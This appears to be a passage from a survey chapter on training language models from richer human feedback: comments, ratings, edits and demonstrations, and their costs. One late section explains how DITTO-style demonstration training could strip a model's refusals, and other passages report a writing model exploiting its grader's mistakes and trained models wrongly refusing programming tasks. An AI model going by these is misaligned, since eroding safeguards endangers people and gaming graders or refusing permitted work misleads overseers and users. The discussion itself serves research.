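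The same thing happens within one person's requests. The user who wanted one email in a formal tone may not want every work email to be formal, yet Kleine Buening and colleagues expect their method to make the model more formal in later ones. Stephan and colleagues call this problem overgeneralisation, and they measured it for 100 pieces of feedback, each of which should apply only in some situations. Their remedy, C3PO (contextualized critiques with constrained preference optimization), builds a training set from a single sentence of feedback:

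1. GPT-4 lists kinds of request to which the feedback could apply, and writes prompts of each kind.
2. It also writes near-scope prompts, which look similar but to which the feedback shouldn't apply. Unrelated prompts come from an existing collection.
3. The model answers all the prompts as it normally would, then revises only the in-scope answers to follow the feedback.
4. Training uses DPO to prefer the revised in-scope answers to the originals. For all the other prompts, it uses SFT on the model's original answers, to keep its behaviour there the same.

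The loss adds these parts together, with λ₁ and λ₂ setting how strongly training protects the old behaviour:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{C3PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(D_{\text{in-scope}}) + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(D_{\text{out-of-scope}}) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(D_{\text{near-scope}})$$

The next table compares C3PO with other ways of applying the same feedback to Mistral 7B. The first score measures how much better the answers follow the feedback where it applies, with a maximum of 1. The second measures how much behaviour changes where it shouldn't, so 0 is ideal. The overall score is the average of the first score and one minus the second.

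| Method | Change where the feedback applies | Change where it doesn't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Feedback in the prompt, reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Context distillation | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Context distillation, protecting other behaviour | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO on in-scope prompts only | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
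| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

Putting the feedback in the prompt produced the largest change in the model's behaviour where the feedback applied, but also a large change where it didn't, despite an instruction to apply the feedback only when relevant. C3PO kept most of the benefit with less than a third of the unwanted change. DPO without protection against unwanted changes had the worst overall score, so other methods that train only on preference pairs made from comments may have the same problem. Models newer than Mistral 7B are probably better at judging when an instruction in their prompt applies.

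A person usually has more than one comment. Stephan and colleagues trained a separate LoRA adapter for each piece of feedback, then added the weights of two adapters together. In tests with ten pairs, the combined model followed both pieces of feedback about as well as separate models followed each one, with no more unwanted changes in behavior. It isn't clear how many adapters one could add before they interfered with each other.

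C3PO also depends on GPT-4 to determine where the feedback applies. That is easy when the feedback specifies the situation, but the student's comment, "too formal", doesn't. If GPT-4 applied the comment only to emails to her advisor, C3PO would train the model to keep the formal style everywhere else, including in emails to her friends. She could prevent this by marking, before training, which generated prompts her comment applies to.

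## What finer feedback costs and when it fails to help

Asking the student to mark where her comment applies gives her one more task. Every richer kind of feedback takes extra work like this, and the work doesn't always produce a better model.

### When separate scores did worse than one

In image generation, for example, *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared a reward model trained on one overall score with reward models that also learned from a separate score for each of several qualities. The extra scores made the feedback more detailed, but each one still described the whole image.

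The researchers used about 5,000 images that two AI systems had made from written prompts. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for a particular use, such as a phone background or a T-shirt. The coarse reward model learned to predict the average of these ratings directly.

The fine-grained model worked in two stages. It first predicted up to 12 attributes. Eight described the image itself, such as whether it was distorted, bright or funny, and four described how well it matched the nouns, verbs, adjectives and relations in the prompt. The model then combined the attributes into a prediction of the overall rating:

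$$\hat{s}(x) = w_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{12} w_k\, f_k(x)$$

Here x is the image with its prompt, f_k(x) is the predicted value of attribute k, and w_k is the learned weight for that attribute. Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck model. Its predictions are easy to inspect, but it can't account for anything that affects people's ratings without affecting one of the 12 attributes.

The coarse model predicted people's ratings better from the same number of images. It also needed fewer labels per image, so its advantage was larger on a fixed budget. When people answered similar questions in a later part of the study, they took 53 seconds on average to make an overall judgement. Judging a single attribute took between 13 seconds (funny) and 56 seconds (distorted). Answering all eight questions about image quality would take about 186 seconds, three and a half times as long as an overall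 judgement.

The coarse model's advantage didn't carry over to choosing new images. When people compared the images that each reward model favoured, they preferred the coarse model's choice 25.6 percent of the time and the fine-grained model's 24.9 percent, and were unsure the rest of the time.

Several things could explain why the extra detail didn't help. AI systems had supplied the attribute labels, and people might have labelled the images differently. The 12 attributes might not have been the ones people cared about, or a weighted sum might have been too simple. Collins and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they knew what made an image good. They wrote a rule that checked whether an image was photorealistic, then visually compelling, then chaotic. The rule used the same AI labels as the training data, which ruled out any mismatch between them.

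This time, the model trained on those three attributes beat the coarse model. Adding the other five image attributes helped little further, and a model trained only on those five did far worse than the coarse model. The two-stage design can therefore benefit from detail when the attributes are right and the labels match the judgement it has to predict. The wrong attributes alone can make it fail, though the experiment can't show whether they or poor labels caused the failure with real ratings.

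A feedback form for the student's emails could fail the same way. If it only had ratings for warmth, grammar and vocabulary, she would have no place to report the wrong day. Free comments and marked passages avoid this problem because she decides what to mention.

Which feedback looks most useful also depends on what researchers use it to predict. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analyses data in which several people judged the same pairs of answers. One person's choice contained most of the information needed to predict the majority's choice, and written comments added only a little. But the majority's choice is a pairwise preference, so this test favours pairwise choices. The comments contained much more information, about 0.9 bits, on how strongly a person preferred one answer.

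Comparisons also have a theoretical advantage. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that they can narrow down a person's reward function further than demonstrations or corrections can. A comparison can rank any two courses of action, whereas a demonstration shows only that one is at least as good as the alternatives from the same starting point. The student's ideal email, for example, doesn't show which of two flawed emails she would rather send. But the proof concerns what comparisons could reveal in total, and a person has time for only a few. The result therefore doesn't contradict the DITTO experiment in which four demonstrations did better than 500 comparisons.

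### Whether stronger models still benefit

Most of the experiments on finer feedback used small models. A stronger model might need such feedback less, or it might make better use of it.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studied tasks where expert judgement is valuable but scarce. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, wrote plans for AI safety experiments. A still stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert and gave each story or plan a written assessment and a score.

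The expert was too expensive to grade every answer, so a copy of the model in training did most of the grading. Reinforcement learning against this grader worked at first, but later the grader's scores kept rising while the expert's scores fell. The researchers responded by collecting fresh feedback from the expert, using it to improve the grader, and continuing training.

The table shows how much of the possible improvement each method achieved. At 100 percent, a method performs as well as a model trained directly on the expert's scores for around 100,000 answers.

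| Method | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Grader with a basic prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Feedback used to improve the writer's prompt, without training | 0% | 25% |
| Feedback turned into a rubric in the grader's prompt | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Grader fine-tuned on the feedback | 80–100% | 100% |

A rubric made Qwen a much better grader but didn't help Haiku, the stronger model, which already graded fairly well with a basic prompt. Fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback helped both models, so Haiku could still learn from the expert, but only when the feedback changed its weights.

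When the researchers trained Qwen's grader only on the expert's scores, without the written assessments, the writing model began to exploit the grader's mistakes within 200 training steps of every update. A grader trained only on the written assessments did as well as one trained on both.

These methods used 3 to 50 times fewer expert judgements than direct training but still needed thousands. The two models also did different tasks, so their strength alone may not explain the difference between them. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

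*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* reports that SDPO, which uses feedback to give each token its own credit, helped stronger models more. SDPO clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the larger Qwen3 models, but only slightly on the smaller ones, and it did worse on an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. The Qwen3 models were trained and tested on the same 131 programming problems, so some of SDPO's greater advantage on the larger models may reflect better memorising.

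Both trends can hold because the two methods use feedback differently. In SDPO, the model has to identify from an error message which parts of its own program caused the error, and a stronger model does this better. A rubric lists what to look for in a good research plan, and a stronger grader can identify more of these things without it, so the rubric adds less.

If this explanation is right, only feedback that no model could have inferred will stay useful as models improve. General advice on writing clear emails should become less useful, while the student's dislike of pleasantries should remain useful. A stronger model is no better able to predict that dislike until she reveals it.

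### One expert, a few examples

Even a person's own judgements can be hard to learn from. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B score business proposals as each of nine experts would. The experts had rated the proposals on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

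The researchers mainly used model editing, which makes a small, targeted change to the weights meant to leave everything else as it was. Average accuracy was 16.1 percent before editing and 21.7 percent after one example. It peaked at 25.4 percent after six examples, and further examples brought no consistent gain.

The choice of example made a large difference. Across ten examples, each tried alone, the average gain ranged from 2.5 to 8.0 percentage points. The best example for one expert was often not the best for another. Chance probably accounts for some of the range in gains, because there were only nine experts and they differed widely. But the result agrees with older research on programming by demonstration, in which a system could learn more from one unusual case than from many similar ones.

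The basic version of the method gave the model a description of the expert's background. Adding the expert's own written account of their criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 points. The experts wrote these accounts after scoring the proposals, so the accounts may give later justifications rather than the criteria they used. The experts may also have relied on knowledge that they couldn't put into words.

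Models learned some qualities much more easily than others. At best, editing raised accuracy from 18 to 45 percent on technical validity, but only from 1 to 7 percent on innovativeness. Lin and colleagues suggest that a model can judge technical validity largely from the proposal, but that judging innovativeness depends on outside knowledge and personal values.

When the experts rescored some proposals about three months later, their own scores had also changed: only 37.5 percent were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. The sample may have been as small as eight scores, since 37.5 percent is exactly three eighths. Still, a model that perfectly reproduced an expert's earlier scores would have failed to match most of the later ones.

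### How long feedback takes to pay off

How long feedback takes depends on the length of the answer. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) timed experienced annotators working on very short summaries. Choosing between two summaries took 62 seconds on average, writing a critique took 183, and writing an ideal summary took 196. Critiquing a short text therefore takes almost as long as writing one. With long answers, annotators spend most of their time reading, which is why marking passages added so little time in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues.

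Writing the feedback can be the quickest part of the job. In *Memento No More* (2025), experts wrote hints to correct the recurring mistakes of AI agents. Each finished hint took about 19 minutes, including about two to write it. The experts spent most of the rest finding the mistake and checking that the hint fixed it.

For the student's short emails, suppose that comparing two drafts takes 10 seconds, marking one takes a minute, editing one takes two minutes, and writing one from scratch takes five. Suppose also that any of the following amounts of feedback would train a model that saves her one minute of corrections on every later email. The 500 comparisons and four demonstrations come from the DITTO experiment, where the comparisons weren't enough to match the demonstrations, so treating them as equal favors comparisons. The other amounts are guesses.

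| Feedback | Time for one user | Emails before it pays off | Time per person if a million people share 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 comparisons | 83 minutes | 83 | 5 seconds |
| 30 marked drafts | 30 minutes | 30 | 1.8 seconds |
| 10 edits | 20 minutes | 20, or none if she would have made them anyway | 1.2 seconds |
| 4 demonstrations | 20 minutes | 20 | 1.2 seconds |

If she writes to her advisor about once a week, the demonstrations take five months to save her as much effort as they required, and the comparisons take a year and a half. Edits give her the most benefit for her effort because she has to correct the drafts anyway. Old emails also take no extra work, if she has suitable ones.

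She should also compare training with writing a better prompt. Suppose a standing instruction takes one minute to write and saves her half a minute per email. She recovers that minute after two emails. The four demonstrations save twice as much time per email but take 19 minutes longer to prepare, so they save more time overall only after 38 emails. For a task she does a few times a year, the instruction is the better choice.

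The last column assumes that a company needs 1,000 times as much feedback to cover everything its users ask for. Even then, the slowest option takes only five seconds per user. Any of the four would save more time than it took by each user's first email, even if the shared model had learned an average taste and so saved far less than a minute. At this scale, the quality of the feedback matters much more than the time spent on it.

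If a million people each wrote four demonstrations to train a personal model, they would spend about 333,000 hours writing them. Training the models would take another 250,000 hours of computing, at the 15 minutes per person that Shaikh and colleagues report for DITTO. People who wrote fewer than 20 such emails would lose time.

Companies also have to pay for checking. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chip company Nvidia collected critiques and edits from more than 7,000 people. Three to five people critiqued each answer, and the researchers kept the three critiques that agreed most. Other people then edited the answer to follow those critiques. At first, many editors ignored the critiques and made whatever changes they thought were needed. Their versions tended to be shorter, probably because deleting text is easier than writing it. The researchers had some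 of this work redone.

### Signals that work well together

Different kinds of feedback can be combined. A 2023 study by Scheurer and colleagues used both critiques and comparisons. A language model revised its summaries to follow people's critiques, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on the revisions with SFT. They also trained a reward model on people's comparisons. For each new post, the trained GPT-3 wrote 64 summaries and the reward model picked the best.

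People preferred these summaries to ones written by skilled annotators 50.8 percent of the time, a better result than with either kind of feedback alone. The critiques helped the model write better summaries, and the comparisons helped it choose among them. Similarly, in the DITTO experiment, comparisons were more useful once demonstrations had moved the drafts closer to the person's style.

The combination also took more of people's time, since a critique and a comparison together take as long as four comparisons, according to the study's timings. A stricter test would have given the comparison-only method four times as much data.

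Nvidia's researchers also found it useful to combine edits with preference pairs. They used SFT to train a model on people's edits, but it often returned the original answer unchanged. A good edit keeps most of the original words, so copying the original gives a low loss on most tokens. The researchers therefore built preference pairs in which a good edit was preferred to an unchanged answer or a careless edit. The model learned what to write from the edits and what to avoid from the pairs. The SFT and DPO losses that Misra and colleagues combined on users' edits have the same two roles.

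Adding more information to the feedback can also lower accuracy. SDPO worked best with program output and the model's own correct solutions together. When the researchers also included the failed attempt in the feedback prompt, accuracy fell from 48.3 to 44.5 percent, and the model was three times as likely to write a program that produced the same output again.

Adding GRPO's single reward to SDPO's token-by-token credit helped the smallest Qwen3 model, which interpreted the feedback unreliably, but slightly hurt the larger ones. This suggests that a coarse signal is most useful as a safeguard when a model can't interpret the finer one well. These results come from the same 131 problems, so they may not hold for new ones.

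### One person's taste and rules for everyone

Scope, as well as time saved, can be a reason to prefer one kind of feedback. Shaikh and colleagues say the preferences in demonstrations are often "local", because people give them for a specific kind of task. They contrast these with principles and pairwise preferences, which usually serve a whole population.

Local feedback suits the student's emails because nobody else needs to agree that her greetings should be cut. But she shouldn't be able to decide how the assistant answers other people's medical questions or describes a political dispute. Those decisions affect people who gave no feedback, so those people have a reasonable claim to know the rule and object to it.

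A written principle lets people see a policy and object to it. A college-admissions assistant, for example, learned from mostly well-off users not to mention grants for poorer students. Nobody chose that policy, and it was hidden in thousands of clicks. If a company had proposed the rule "Don't mention Pell Grants", people would have objected immediately. The opposite rule, "Mention financial aid when it could be relevant", would protect the poorer students, whose preferences were outnumbered in the comparisons.

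Principles can also lack legitimacy. A company can publish a rule without giving the public any say in it, and a vague rule leaves the decision to whichever model interprets it. People may also disagree for good reasons. Lin and colleagues argue that a system for subjective judgements should represent a range of expert views instead of imitating one supposedly correct expert.

Developers could reasonably use public principles for matters that affect other people, such as honesty and safety, and personal feedback for style within those limits. The boundary won't always be clear. A user who edits every caveat out of her drafts may prefer brevity, or she may be training the model to overstate its claims. It also isn't known what happens when a developer trains a general model on a large pool of local feedback, a question Shaikh and colleagues leave for future research.

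### Training a model out of its safeguards

Demonstrations change a model efficiently, which makes them useful but also risky. Shaikh and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that DITTO may be "especially useful" for undoing a model's alignment. They didn't test this, but the method's design explains the concern, because DITTO ranks the user's demonstrations above anything the model writes, whatever the demonstrations contain. If they complied with requests that the model normally refuses, its refusals would rank below them, and training would make refusals less likely.

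Other kinds of training can also remove safeguards, but DITTO is a particular concern because a few texts and 15 minutes of training can change a model noticeably. A company that runs the training itself can inspect the demonstrations and test the resulting model before anyone uses it. It can't enforce these checks once people can download a model's weights and train it on their own computers.

Damage can also be accidental. DITTO's models often refused to write programs after training on emails and articles, although nothing in the data discouraged programming. Safeguards might weaken in a similar way, so a developer would need to test for this separately. Switching off the adapter restores the original behaviour, but the person who controls the adapter has to choose to do it.

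Shaikh and colleagues weigh these risks against the current situation, in which a few large companies decide how most models behave and reveal little about how they decide. Personal training would give some of that power to users, including those who would misuse it.

### Checking preferences stored in weights

The student can read a standing instruction, but she can check a preference stored in an adapter only by trying new prompts, ideally with the adapter on and then off.

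Testing can reveal common problems, but it is much harder to rule out rare ones. To be 95 percent confident that a fault occurs in fewer than one answer in 1,000, a tester would need to see about 3,000 answers without it. A company with a million personal adapters would need about three billion answers to check them all to that standard. Even this would cover only the kinds of prompt the tester included, so an adapter that behaves well in ordinary emails could still behave badly on an untested subject.

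A person can also check by reading the training data, since seven emails take only a few minutes to read. But more than one rule can fit those emails, and reading them doesn't reveal which one the model has learned. For example, it might drop greetings only for the advisor or for everyone.

A developer could also ask a model to describe the preference in words and show the description to the user. The description would be much easier to check, but it might be incomplete or wrong. For example, the experts' written criteria usually made predictions of those experts' scores less accurate. Even if the user approves the description, the model's weights may contain a different preference.
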